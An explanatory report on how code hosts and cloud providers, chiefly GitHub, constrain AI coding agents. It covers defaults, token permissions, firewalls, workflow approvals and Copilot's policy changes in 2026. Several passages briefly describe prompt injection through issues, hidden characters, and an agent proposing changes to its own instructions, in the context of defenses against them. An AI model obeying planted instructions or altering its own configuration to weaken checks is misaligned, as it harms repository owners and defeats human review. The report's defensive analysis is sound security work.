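# How Code Hosting and Cloud Platforms Regulate AI Coding Agents

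## What coding agents depend on and how a platform can regulate them

An AI coding agent is a system that carries out software tasks over many steps by editing files, running commands and calling other services. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. These agents depend on platforms, which are services that other people use to build, store, run or distribute software. The code sits in one company's storage, runs on a second company's computers and may reach its users through a third company's store. The companies that own these platforms decide much of what an agent can do there, often before any legislature or court has considered the question. They are therefore de facto regulators, meaning private bodies whose rules constrain conduct in practice even though no law has given them that role.

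Agents opened 17 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub in March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. Daigle expects commits (the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history) to pass 14 billion in 2026, up from 1 billion in 2025. At that volume, changing one setting on GitHub affects many agents at once.

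### From a request to running software

Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of Claude Code, gives the example of a developer who asks for a like button. Suppose she works for a company that runs a recipe site. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists three phases in the agent's work: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent searches the project's files to learn how the pages work, writes the code for the button and runs the tests. If a test fails, it repeats the phases. Then it returns the result for her to check.

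The model developer trains the language model that chooses each of a coding agent's steps, and the agent maker builds the program that opens files and runs commands for the model. Anthropic plays both roles for Claude Code. Other agent makers pay for access to a model they do not own.

So far the button exists only in the developer's working copy. The company keeps the site's code and its history in a repository on a code host such as GitHub. The agent uploads its changes and opens a pull request so that colleagues can review them before anyone merges them. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, list five functions of a pull request. It groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records why the project accepted or rejected them, and records who proposed and approved them. It also lets people propose changes without write access,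 which is the right to alter the repository directly. A code host that changes its rules for pull requests therefore affects all five functions.

Opening the pull request starts a workflow, an automated job that the code host runs when something happens in a repository. This workflow repeats the tests on GitHub's machines. After a colleague approves the change and merges it, a second workflow makes the button available to visitors by sending the new version to a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose servers run the site.

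Each time the agent moves from one company's system to another's, it needs a credential. This is usually an access token, a secret string that lets a program act on a platform. The token's scope is the set of resources and actions it covers. A token for the like button might cover one repository and allow the agent to open pull requests but not merge them. A token with a wider scope might also allow it to delete the site's database. The platform checks what the token permits, which may be far more than the developer meant to allow.

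The remaining party is the customer's administrator, who manages the company's accounts at GitHub and AWS. She decides which agents the staff may use and what each token permits, and the developer, as the user, works within those limits. The administrator can only grant permissions that the platforms offer. If a cloud provider has no token that permits updates but forbids deletions, she cannot issue one.

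### Four means of control

A platform can constrain an agent in four ways, and most platforms use several together.

| Means | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | A setting applies unless someone with the authority to change it does so | A GitHub repository takes pull requests from outsiders until its maintainer limits them or turns them off |
| Permissions | The platform's software carries out only the actions within a token's scope | A read-only token lets an agent study code but not alter it |
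| Admission to a marketplace | The owner of a store decides which products it will list | Apple reviews an app before customers can find it in the App Store |
| Contract terms or prices | The platform attaches conditions or a cost to use | A website's terms of service forbid automated access |

Permissions prevent an agent from taking an action, while contract terms leave the action possible but threaten a consequence afterward, such as a closed account or a lawsuit. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, point out that the two are more useful to platforms in combination, because a company can then sue someone who both evaded its technical barrier and broke its terms. They name Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms now restrict automated access.

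Defaults regulate customers because many never change them and because the platform decides which settings exist, though the option to change them makes defaults look like the mildest of the four. Treude and Baltes record that GitHub only recently gave maintainers, the people who run a project, a way to disable pull requests or to limit how many each outsider can have open at once. Before that, maintainers who wanted either control had to build a substitute. GitHub's controls on its own Copilot agent are a fuller example of regulation by default.

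### Code as a form of regulation

*The Law of the Horse* (1999), by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, supplies much of the theory behind this. Lessig argues that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law and social norms both threaten punishment after the fact, but a government imposes the first and a community the second. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it, makes some acts difficult or impossible, as walls do with snooping. On computer networks, code plays this role by setting conditions of entry, such as whether a service requires a password. All four together regulate any given act, and they may support or undercut one another.

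The regulation of coding agents fits this scheme well. Permissions and defaults are code, and prices are part of the market. Contract terms have legal force because courts enforce them, while admission to a marketplace is part contract and part code. Norms come from the customs of open-source projects, whose members have their own views on how a considerate contributor uses AI tools.

In a later essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, he warned that people who wanted government kept off the internet were wrong to believe they were choosing freedom over regulation: "when government steps aside, it's not as if nothing takes its place." Private interests take its place, and their programmers choose which values the system protects. A digital certificate, for example, can be designed to prove only that the holder is an adult, or to disclose name, address and profession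 along with age. Both designs are feasible. Which one gets built depends on the developers' incentives, so the code will not protect privacy unless customers or the law demand it.

Access tokens present a similar choice. A provider can offer dozens of narrow scopes or one token that grants access to everything. Narrow scopes take engineering effort, and customers may not think to ask for them until something has gone wrong. Lessig favored a cautious remedy, which was to let the market develop first and then test what it produced against constitutional values, as courts test acts of Congress.

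### Private firms as rule-makers and enforcers

Lessig's argument establishes that code constrains people but doesn't explain how a company comes to police other companies. Van Loo (2020) addresses this in *The New Gatekeepers*. He shows that over two decades, American agencies have pushed the largest firms to supervise the businesses around them. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica gained access to millions of Facebook users' accounts, the complaint against Facebook was chiefly that it had failed to restrain a third party. Van Loo calls a company in this position an "enforcer-firm". It reserves a right of inspection in its contracts, looks for violations, and pressures or punishes violators.

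The sanction explains why this works. An outside auditor who refuses to sign a client's report can lose the client. An enforcer-firm is itself the customer, or a partner the other business cannot do without, and its main penalty is to stop dealing with the offender, which can be devastating. GitHub and AWS hold the same card against an agent maker whose customers keep their code and servers there. ("Gatekeeper" also has a narrower legal meaning in the EU's Digital Markets Act, where it denotes a company that the European Commission has designated as an important gateway between businesses and their customers.)

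The firms Van Loo describes, however, act on a public mandate, while most of the rules that bind coding agents have none behind them. A platform's rule binds because the company owns the system and the customer accepted the contract, rather than because a legislature with lawful authority enacted it, so the company need not show that the rule serves any public purpose. Pattison and colleagues describe the resulting freedom to block agents as practically unlimited.

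An American agency must also ordinarily publish a draft rule and take public comments before adopting it. Van Loo observes that enforcement by private firms has no such stage. A platform can change a default or a price without consulting the people affected, though it must give any notice its contracts promise.

The fullest account of appeals is Van Loo's *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2020), which studied how Amazon, Facebook, Airbnb and Google settle disputes and found that the same company writes the rule, enforces it and hears the complaint. Amazon sometimes removes a merchant because of a rival's accusation, and some of those accusations are made up. Federal law, by contrast, requires a credit card company that rules on a disputed charge to give timely notice and investigate reasonably. Public Knowledge's *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021) argues for similar duties on dominant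 platforms: a chance to challenge the threatened action, an impartial decision-maker, and a decision supported by the facts. Some procedures of this kind already exist. Chu's *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (2026) compares Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions on content, with the redress available under the EU's Digital Services Act. But the board grew out of disputes about speech, which are very different from an agent maker's complaint that its token has stopped working.

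The contrast is least clear on accountability. Voters can remove legislators and courts can strike down rules, but Van Loo, citing the legal scholar Rachel Barkow, notes that much of public agencies' enforcement also escapes judicial review. He also sees possible advantages in private enforcers, which often sell to the public and may care what it thinks. Regulators already watch these firms closely, so overseeing them in this role should be easier than starting to supervise a new category of firms, such as outside auditors. In the published version of his article on procedure, Van Loo (2021) calls for mandatory procedures on the condition that the largest platforms "face limited competition". Customers who can switch platforms have some remedy even if the appeal process is poor.

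### Who should supply the rules

Lock-in, the cost and difficulty of moving to another provider, weakens a customer's power to refuse new terms. Code is easy to copy, but the data and settings around it are harder to move. When Harness, a vendor of software delivery tools, built a rival host, it advertised that it would carry over customers' "pull requests, labels, webhooks, and branch rules" from GitHub (quoted in Treude and Baltes). Interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together through shared formats or interfaces, reduces lock-in. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, is an attempt at interoperability.

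*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from the need for shared systems of this kind. Most safety research tries to improve the agent itself, which the paper compares to training drivers. Roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. The paper uses "agent infrastructure" for the equivalent technical systems and protocols, which sit outside the agent and shape its dealings with others. It says this infrastructure should attribute actions to an identifiable agent or person, shape how agents interact with services and each other, and help detect and undo harm. For the like button, that could mean an identifier on the agent's changes, a monitor that pauses the agent before a risky command, and a way to roll the site back.

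Access tokens already do part of the first job, but Chan and colleagues note that each token is specific to one service. A GitHub token cannot connect an agent's actions on GitHub with its actions at the cloud provider, or trace the work of helper agents to the agent that launched them.

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies can supply much of this infrastructure. Customers prefer agents they can control, so companies will build limited permissions, previews and undo functions without being ordered to. Websites want to admit useful agents and shut out spam, so they will build ways to tell the two apart. These incentives fail for systemic risks, such as one malicious instruction that hijacks the same agent at many firms, because few buyers choose a product for its protection against such risks. Chan is also unsure that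 private infrastructure will be neutral, meaning that it works well for all agents, or interoperable. He had found no evidence of either problem when he wrote, but recommended that governments watch for both. The only gap he thought clearly required government was access to the systems that verify official IDs.

Waiting can do harm if the wrong design spreads first. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, which does not verify what they announce. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but adoption has been slow because its benefits arrive only once enough networks have switched. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants public institutions in place earlier, including a registration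 system for autonomous agents and a market in which private companies provide regulatory services.

A harder problem for private supply is conflict of interest, which arises when someone who makes decisions for or about others stands to gain from the outcome. The conflict can affect how the agent itself acts. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the law on people who act for others, where loyalty to the person represented is a central concern. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) warns of "shadow principals", such as a platform or an advertiser, whose wishes the agent also serves without the user's knowledge. Conflict can also affect the rules, because a platform may sell its own (first-party) agent while setting the terms for other companies' (third-party) agents. GitHub is in that position because it sells Copilot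 and also supports Claude and Codex inside customers' repositories (GitHub, *Periodic code scanning of inactive repositories*, 2026).

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect platform companies to use that position. They argue that, by default, the successful agents will come from companies that already have the users, data and money, or from challengers who want to become platforms themselves. These agents will work best with their owner's other products, and over the years they will learn so much about their users that switching will be harder than leaving a website is today. The paper proposes instead an "agent advocate" that the user controls and that serves nobody else. It would need public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, open standards, and competition rules that could stop platforms from blocking agents.

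Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the objections that platform agents may be more convenient and secure, that people may prefer them, and that a company building loyal agents today could later stop. Central control also makes misconduct easier to police, so a decentralised economy of agents would be riskier and would need credentials, protocols and clearing-houses to make it safe. This is close to what Chan and colleagues ask for, in a paper that shares an author, Seth Lazar, but the two papers differ on how far to trust a platform with that infrastructure.

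Both papers are arguments about what is likely to happen, and the critics' examples come mostly from shopping, search and social media. A software company with an administrator and a lawyer may bargain better than a shopper, but it may also have ten years of workflows on one host, which would make it harder to leave.

Platforms have good reasons for some restrictions on agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists preventing fraud, protecting privacy and managing system load, but adds that a blanket ban on agents acting for users may instead protect the platform from a new competitor for its customers. A platform can easily defend a limit on pull requests from all outsiders as load management, but would need another explanation if the limit exempted its own agent. Outsiders cannot always tell which kind of limit they face. Chan suggests that bot-blocking systems could secretly exempt favoured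 agents, and Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms should disclose how they treat agents and use the least restrictive means of preventing a concrete harm.

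## GitHub's default controls on its own Copilot agent

The Copilot cloud agent, called the Copilot coding agent until spring 2026, is GitHub's own coding agent. It runs on machines that GitHub manages, not on the developer's computer, and takes much of its work from issues, which describe a bug to fix or a feature to add. Suppose the developer at the recipe company writes an issue asking for the like button and assigns it to Copilot. The work has to pass a series of controls before the button reaches the site. GitHub requires some of these controls for all customers and lets them switch off the rest.

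Who can switch the controls off depends on GitHub's three levels, each with its own administrators: repository, organisation and enterprise. An organisation is a shared account that owns repositories, and an enterprise is an account that groups organisations, which might suit a company with several divisions. One person may do all three jobs at the recipe company, while a bank's enterprise owner may never have met the people who run its repositories.

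### From the issue to the merge

Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent there, according to GitHub's *Application card*, which describes what the company's agents do and where they fall short. A visitor to a public repository can file an issue but can't assign it to Copilot. This restriction hinders prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. GitHub also filters out hidden characters, which an attacker could use to hide instructions from human readers. Neither measure removes the risk, because someone with write access can still assign Copilot an issue that a stranger wrote.

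A feature called automations also lets users start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub offers it only in private and internal repositories, which the public cannot see.

Copilot works on a temporary machine that GitHub destroys at the end of the session. It can access only the repository it is working on and write to only one branch, a line of work separate from the main version of the code. If someone calls it into an existing pull request, it writes to that pull request's branch; otherwise, it creates a new branch. It cannot merge anything or write to the default branch, which usually holds the main version, so any faulty code stays on the branch it was written on until a person merges it. GitHub also withholds the secrets (passwords and tokens) that the repository's ordinary workflows use, and gives the agent only secrets that an administrator has set aside for it.

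Customers can add to these limits, since their branch rules apply to Copilot just as they do to human developers. GitHub suggests requiring a designated team to approve any edit to the files that configure Copilot. Without such a rule, the agent could propose a change to its own instructions and a hurried reviewer might approve it.

The agent may need to download software libraries from the internet. A firewall blocks connections to any address outside an allowlist, to stop a malfunctioning or misled agent from sending private code to a stranger's server. GitHub's recommended allowlist covers the places where programmers usually get packages, along with a few services those downloads depend on. If the agent tries to fetch an icon from a design firm's website, for example, the firewall blocks the request, and a warning in the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach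 it. An administrator who trusts the firm can then allow its whole domain or only one part of its site.

At first, each repository's administrators managed its firewall. In July 2025 GitHub (2025) gave them a settings page where they could add allowed addresses, turn off the recommended allowlist or turn off the firewall entirely. In April 2026 GitHub gave organisation owners the same powers over all their repositories at once (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*). Owners can also add addresses that no repository can remove, and stop repositories from adding their own. By default, all these settings leave the choice to each repository, so the release changed nothing for an organisation until its owner acted. If the owner never does, each repository may have a different firewall policy.

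GitHub says the firewall does not cover every process or environment the agent may use, and that a sophisticated attack may get around it. The company describes it as protection for common scenarios that "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". A customer with valuable code has reason to limit what the agent can read, since the firewall may not stop every leak.

Before the agent finishes the pull request, GitHub scans the new code for known kinds of vulnerability, passwords left in it, and outside libraries with reported flaws. Copilot code review, a separate GitHub product, also checks the code. GitHub promises that the agent will then try to fix whatever these tools find, but not that it will succeed, and advises customers to use Copilot code review as a supplement to human review. Repository administrators can switch off any of the tools to speed up the agent or avoid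 conflicts with other security products. In June 2026, GitHub extended its automatic security scans to other companies' agents (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

Opening the pull request would ordinarily start the recipe company's workflows on GitHub Actions, the service that runs them. When the pull request comes from Copilot, GitHub holds the workflows until someone with write access has looked at the changes and clicked a button. Workflows may have access to secrets or permission to alter the repository, so code that runs inside one could do things the agent cannot do directly. GitHub asks reviewers to be especially alert to edits to workflow files.

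Requiring approval before Copilot's Actions workflows run delays test results. A team that receives thirty pull requests a day from Copilot has to click at least thirty times before it learns whether its tests pass. In March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets repository administrators skip the approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that some customers may prefer faster feedback "despite the risks". The settings page warns that the change "may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access". Even when approval is required, it is a weaker check than it looks, because the developer who assigned the issue already has the write access needed to approve the run herself.

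When a developer asks Copilot to write a pull request, GitHub does not count the developer's approval toward the number the repository requires. GitHub does not normally let people approve their own pull requests, but Copilot is the author of these pull requests, so without a further rule developers could have the agent write their code and then approve it as independent reviewers.

TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* gives a broader version, in which the developer who prompts the agent cannot approve its pull request. How much this protects a repository depends on its approval requirement. If the recipe company requires one approval, a colleague has to give it, but if it requires none, the developer can merge the button change herself without anyone else reviewing it.

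After the merge, the project's history lists Copilot as the author of the changes and the developer who requested them as co-author. GitHub signs each commit so that readers can tell it came from the agent unaltered, and links it to a log of the session. If the code later fails, the developer's company can find out who asked for it and how the agent wrote it.

### Fixed and adjustable controls

| Control | Fixed or adjustable | Who can loosen it |
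|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | Fixed | Nobody |
| The agent writes to one branch of one repository and cannot merge | Fixed | Nobody |
| Signed commits name the agent and the person who started it | Fixed | Nobody |
| Firewall and recommended allowlist | Adjustable, on by default | Organisation owners, or repository administrators where the organisation leaves them the choice (the default) |
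| Extra addresses on the allowlist | Adjustable | Organisation owners, and repository administrators unless the organisation forbids it |
| Security scans and automatic code review | Adjustable, on by default | Repository administrators |
| Human approval before workflows run | Adjustable, on by default | Repository administrators |
| The requester's approval does not count | Fixed, but only matters where the repository requires approvals | Whoever sets the repository's approval rules |

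The fixed controls limit what the agent can do by itself. The adjustable ones mostly concern what happens to its code afterward, and repository administrators can often loosen them. An enterprise owner who wants a person to approve every workflow run cannot enforce that requirement. GitHub notes that repository administrators will be able to disable the approval, and advises enterprise owners to "communicate with them in advance" about the preferred setting.

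The person who runs a repository is arguably well placed to decide whether to require approval, because she knows whether its workflows handle anything sensitive. In a repository that holds only documentation, the approval may be a waste of time. But a mistake may also harm people who had no part in her decision, for example if a workflow leaks a token for the company's main database.

### Policies that used to start disabled

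These controls apply only if the developer has access to the agent, which Copilot policies determine. An enterprise owner can enable a feature, disable it or let organisations decide, and organisation owners can restrict it further. According to GitHub, an enterprise can also choose which organisations receive the cloud agent.

Most of these policies attach to the person's licence, not to the code. If the recipe company disables the cloud agent and then hires a contractor who pays for Copilot herself, the company's policy does not apply to her. She might not have chosen to enable the agent, since GitHub had it on by default for the individual Pro and Pro+ plans by April 2026. To keep the agent out of its repositories regardless of who is using it, an enterprise needs a separate control called "Block Copilot cloud agent". Organisation owners can also block it from particular repositories.

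GitHub was long cautious with business customers. In November 2025 it fixed a fault in how enterprise settings passed to organisations (GitHub, 2025). After the fix, any policy that an enterprise owner had never configured was disabled by default in every organisation below, and the organisations could not enable it themselves. GitHub said it wanted policies to "remain restricted unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates" them. In May 2026 GitHub still blocked enterprises by default from using the cloud agent and from using other companies' MCP servers to reach outside tools.

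Over the following months GitHub reversed that position, beginning with the choice of language models. In July, it announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that new models would be on by default, so administrators would no longer have to enable each one. Customers had 28 days to opt out. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) lists Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 among the models that then appeared for organisations that had not changed the setting.

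On 24 September GitHub gave administrators another 28 days to choose a default for current and future Copilot features. The default could be enabled, disabled, or left to organisations. It was initially set to enabled, so on 22 October any generally available feature that an administrator had never configured switched on, including code review and the use of MCP servers. Settings that administrators had chosen explicitly did not change, and preview features stayed off until someone opted in.

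Convective, a consultancy that sells help with such settings, objected in *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* that this kind of default amounts to "a change nobody reviewed". It recommended that companies with no process for reviewing new AI features start with everything disabled. It was most concerned about MCP servers, because they let Copilot reach beyond the code.

In late August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge its Copilot cloud agent with the Copilot chat on its website and in its mobile app, no earlier than 28 September. A single policy, on by default, would replace the separate ones. Companies that opted out would lose Copilot on both the website and the mobile app. GitHub would also keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days.

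Copilot agent sessions on GitHub's machines run in either GitHub Actions or a cloud sandbox, which is lighter and faster. In August, sandboxes were still in preview and had their own policy, disabled by default, according to GitHub's *Enabling or disabling cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise*. By November, GitHub's *Managing cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise* described a policy called "Copilot in the cloud", enabled by default, that controls whether staff can run agents on GitHub's machines. Sandboxes no longer have a separate setting, so a company that wants to keep its staff out of them has to withhold Copilot's other cloud features as well.

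The new default also fits poorly with GitHub's guide for enterprise owners, which recommends planning policies, branch rules and the handling of secrets before enabling Copilot in the cloud. If an owner does nothing, the agent may be available before any of that planning is done.

GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) says that models still start disabled if they require data retention or are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. When GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, administrators on the Business and Enterprise plans had to turn it on because it retains data. GitHub was less careful with its own longer retention of chats, which came with a policy that starts enabled.

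GitHub has a commercial interest in the new defaults because it meters Copilot's use in AI credits. Each code review uses credits, and code review was among the features that the October policy could switch on. In September GitHub also raised the default effort level of those reviews from "Lite" to "Balanced" and suggested that customers check how this would affect their usage. Customers benefit too, since developers get new models without waiting for an administrator to act. But people who don't want a feature now have to opt out, whereas previously it stayed off unless someone opted in.

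### Newer designs for approval and writing

Copilot also runs on developers' own computers, through a command-line tool, a desktop app and the code editor Visual Studio Code. The cloud agent's branch limits and firewall are of little use there, so GitHub relies on users to approve the agent's actions. The command-line tool, for example, requests permission before it changes a file or runs a potentially dangerous command. This is tedious on a long task, and users can allow everything instead. According to the *Application card*, people who run the tool in its most autonomous mode typically allow everything.

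Assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 26 October 2026, are a middle option. Before Copilot runs a command, opens a web address or accesses a file, a language model evaluates the request. If the model classes it as clearly safe, Copilot proceeds. Otherwise, the developer has to approve it. When Copilot is working on the like button, for example, the model might allow a command that lists the site's files but refer one that deletes a folder to the developer.

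Whether this loosens control depends on what the developer did before. Someone who read every request carefully now sees fewer of them and won't notice when the model wrongly judges one safe. For someone who had allowed everything, the model's verdicts add a check. Many people probably fall between the two, approving requests with less attention as the day goes on, and they may review a shorter list more carefully. GitHub's announcement has no figures on how often the model errs, so the overall effect is hard to judge from outside.

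Enterprise administrators have more control over the agent's permissions than over workflow approval. They can prohibit only the option to allow everything, or prohibit assisted permissions as well. They can also set the default mode for new sessions, and developers can switch only to another mode the enterprise permits. If the default is unavailable or violates enterprise policy, the session falls back to manual approval.

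GitHub Agentic Workflows also limit the damage an agent can do, by separating it from the power to change things. They reached general release on 28 October 2026, on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans. A maintainer describes a recurring task in plain English, and the tool translates the description into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow that runs a coding agent (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Typical tasks are sorting issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation.

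By default the agent in such a workflow can only read. Separate jobs with narrow permissions make any changes, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). Suppose the recipe company uses a workflow to label new issues as bugs, requests or questions. The agent reads an issue and proposes a label, and a second job, which can only add labels, applies it. If a malicious issue causes the agent to try to delete the site's code, the worst result is a wrong label, because neither the agent nor the second job has permission to delete code.

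This protection is more reliable than an approval button because it does not depend on a person's attention or a model's judgement of what is safe. However, InfoQ notes that it does not cover workflows in which the maintainer grants write permission directly or adds custom jobs. A maintainer who finds the separate jobs inconvenient can therefore give up much of the benefit. The design also suits small, predictable actions better than open-ended ones. A job that can only add labels is easy to restrict, but a job that submits new code has to accept whatever the agent wrote, so someone still has to review it.

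### How far a default binds

Before the change of 22 October, leaving a feature unconfigured had the same effect as disabling it, so an enterprise owner who had decided against the feature could do either. On 22 October, the feature stayed off where the owner had disabled it, but switched on where the owner had left it unconfigured, unless the owner had seen the notice and responded. Where it switched on, GitHub changed what developers could do without anyone at the company making a new decision. As a rough test of whether defaults regulate anyone, the change shows that they can, but only for customers who have not made an explicit choice.

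The scale of the effect depends on how many customers keep the defaults. GitHub is in a position to know, since before the October change it showed administrators a banner with the number of their eligible policies that were still unconfigured. But each administrator saw only her own company's count, which doesn't show how common it is to keep the defaults. GitHub's policy of switching on unconfigured features is indirect evidence that the number is large, since it would achieve little if nearly every administrator had configured them.

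If the developer at the recipe company is not a repository administrator, she cannot change the workflow approval setting, just as she cannot change the rule that Copilot can't merge. She has to comply because she lacks that authority, and she would still have to if her administrator had deliberately kept the setting. The default determines whose decision she is complying with, and until an administrator acts, that decision is GitHub's and not her employer's.

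The claim also fails for people whom a default protects. Visitors to the recipe site cannot change the firewall or the workflow approval either, and if they have accounts there, a leaked token might expose their email addresses. They depend on a repository administrator who can remove the protection without telling them, so the defaults have no extra force just because visitors cannot change them. The enterprise owner who wants workflow approval everywhere is in a similar position, despite having the highest rank in the company's account. A fixed rule would serve both of them far better than a default, even a sensible one.

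The default requiring workflow approval barely constrains repository administrators, who can turn it off in under a minute. An enterprise owner who wants to allow chat on GitHub's website but not agents running in the cloud has less control, because GitHub no longer offers separate policies for the two.

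## GitHub's permissions for other companies' agents

Because GitHub runs Copilot's cloud agent, it can restrict the agent to one branch and require approval before its workflows run. An agent that runs on a developer's laptop or another company's servers uses a token to access GitHub, and the type of token largely determines what the agent can do there.

### Four kinds of access

The simplest kind is a personal access token, which works like a password. The developer creates one in her GitHub settings and gives it to the agent, which can then act as her. GitHub has two versions. The older one, the classic token, lets her choose broad scopes but not individual repositories. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, it covers all her personal repositories and every repository she can reach in her organisations. An agent that works on private code needs the "repo" scope.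 GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* says this scope grants read and write access to code, and also covers a repository's list of collaborators and some of the organisation's resources, such as team memberships. A classic token need not have an expiry date, but GitHub removes it after a year without use.

A fine-grained token gives narrower access. The developer picks one owner (herself or an organisation), then the repositories, then a permission for each type of resource, such as write access to code but only read access to issues. By default, GitHub limits these tokens to 366 days in organisations. An organisation can also require one of its owners to approve each token, and until then the token can read only public material.

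Fine-grained tokens are safer than classic tokens but can take longer to get, because an organisation may require approval for them. Classic tokens need no approval, and GitHub notes that they can reach an organisation's resources unless the organisation has restricted them. A developer who doesn't want to wait can create a classic token and use it immediately, but it exposes far more. An owner can prevent this by blocking classic tokens, but some jobs still require them. For example, fine-grained tokens don't work for contributing to a public repository where the developer is not a member, which is how many people contribute to open-source projects. GitHub says it will close such gaps over time.

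The third kind of access is through an OAuth app. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorise one service to act for her on another without sharing her password. The agent maker registers the app, and the developer sees a page listing the scopes it requests and clicks to agree. The scopes are the same broad ones, and the app can use them on every repository the developer can reach. An organisation can require an owner to approve the app first. OAuth app tokens used to last until someone revoked them or they went unused for a year. In August GitHub (2026) introduced tokens that expire after eight hours. Each comes with a refresh token, valid for six months, which the app exchanges for a new pair. New apps use these expiring tokens by default.

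GitHub recommends the fourth kind, a GitHub App, for most agents. An organisation owner or repository administrator installs it on chosen repositories, with the specific permissions the agent's maker requested. The app can act under its own name, using an installation token that lasts an hour, or on behalf of a user who has authorised it. It keeps working when the person who installed it leaves the company. Its request limit can grow with the number of repositories and users, whereas an OAuth app shares its user's limit of 5,000 requests an hour.

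| Access | Who grants it | What it covers | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | The developer, unless the organisation blocks such tokens | Every repository she can reach, within broad scopes | On a date she may set, or after a year without use |
| Fine-grained personal token | The developer, with an owner's approval where the organisation requires it | Chosen repositories of one owner, with specific permissions | On a date she sets, within 366 days by default in organisations |
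| OAuth app | The developer, with an owner's approval where the organisation requires it | Every repository she can reach, within broad scopes | After eight hours by default for new apps; older apps' tokens may last until someone revokes them |
| GitHub App | An organisation owner or repository administrator | Chosen repositories, with specific permissions | After one hour when it acts as itself, or eight hours by default when it acts for a user |

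### One repository out of 40

Suppose the developer at the recipe company can reach 40 repositories and wants an agent to fix a bug in one of them, the recipe site. If she gives the agent a classic token with the "repo" scope, it can read all 40 and change the code wherever she has write access. In repositories that she administers, it could also add a stranger as a collaborator. The agent may never look at the other 39, but a malicious instruction in an issue could lead it to do so, and a thief who copied the token from her laptop would have the same access.

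GitHub has some ways to limit the harm. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* says that GitHub automatically revokes any token uploaded to a public repository, and that anyone who finds a leaked token elsewhere can report it. Neither measure helps if the thief keeps the token private.

Now suppose the company installs the agent's GitHub App only on the recipe site's repository, with write access to code and pull requests. Someone who stole an installation token could read that repository's private code and upload harmful code to it for up to an hour, but could not reach other private repositories or change who has access to this one. App permissions apply to a whole repository, so the company needs a separate branch rule to stop the agent from changing the main version.

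A fine-grained token for the same repository would expose about as much code, but probably for weeks. It would also make the agent harder to tell apart from the developer, because the agent would act under her account. When a GitHub App acts for a user, GitHub shows the app's badge beside the user's picture and records in the audit log that the request came through an app.

When an app acts for a user, GitHub lets it do only what both the app and the user have permission to do. Suppose the recipe company installs the app on 12 repositories, and the developer has access to nine of them and to 31 others. When the app acts for her, it can use only the nine. The same rule applies to each action. If she can read one of the nine but not change it, the agent can't change it for her, even if the app has write permission. If she can edit issues but the app has no permission for issues, the agent can't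 edit them either.

When the app acts as itself, her permissions no longer limit what it can access. Its token can cover all 12 repositories, including three that she cannot open. Unless the agent maker checks who is asking, she could use the agent to see their code. The maker can reduce this risk by requesting a token with narrower access for each task. GitHub (2024) describes this as a way for an app with wide access to take only what it currently needs. The agent maker decides whether to do this, and the customer can only set the maximum access by choosing which repositories and permissions to grant the app.

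### The changes of October 2026

On 13 October GitHub (2026) released a set of changes meant to move developers off classic tokens and reduce the number of sensitive permissions that apps request. One of the changes is a new permission that covers only creating repositories. Previously, an agent that created repositories needed a permission that also let it delete repositories or transfer them to someone else, so administrators had to reject the agent or accept that risk.

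Another new permission lets a program add a repository to an app's installation or remove it. Until October, a program could do this only with the broad "repo" scope. The company could use the new permission to give an agent access to the recipe site when a task starts and remove that access afterward. The permission still needs care, because a program that holds it for a repository can connect that repository to any app installed in the organisation.

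GitHub loosened its installation rules at the same time. An app that requests access to the organisation itself, and not only to repositories, still needs an owner's approval. Once an owner has approved it, repository administrators can now add their own repositories to it. GitHub's reason is that adding a repository does not increase the app's access to the organisation, but it does give the app access to that repository's contents. An owner who approved an agent for the company's documentation may later find that an administrator has also given it access to the payment system's code.

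Owners who dislike this can restrict installations to themselves, using a setting GitHub (2025) made generally available in December 2025. Before that setting existed, any repository administrator, including one from outside the company, could install an app that asked only for repository permissions. The looser rule is the default, so owners who relied on the old restriction have to notice that it is gone.

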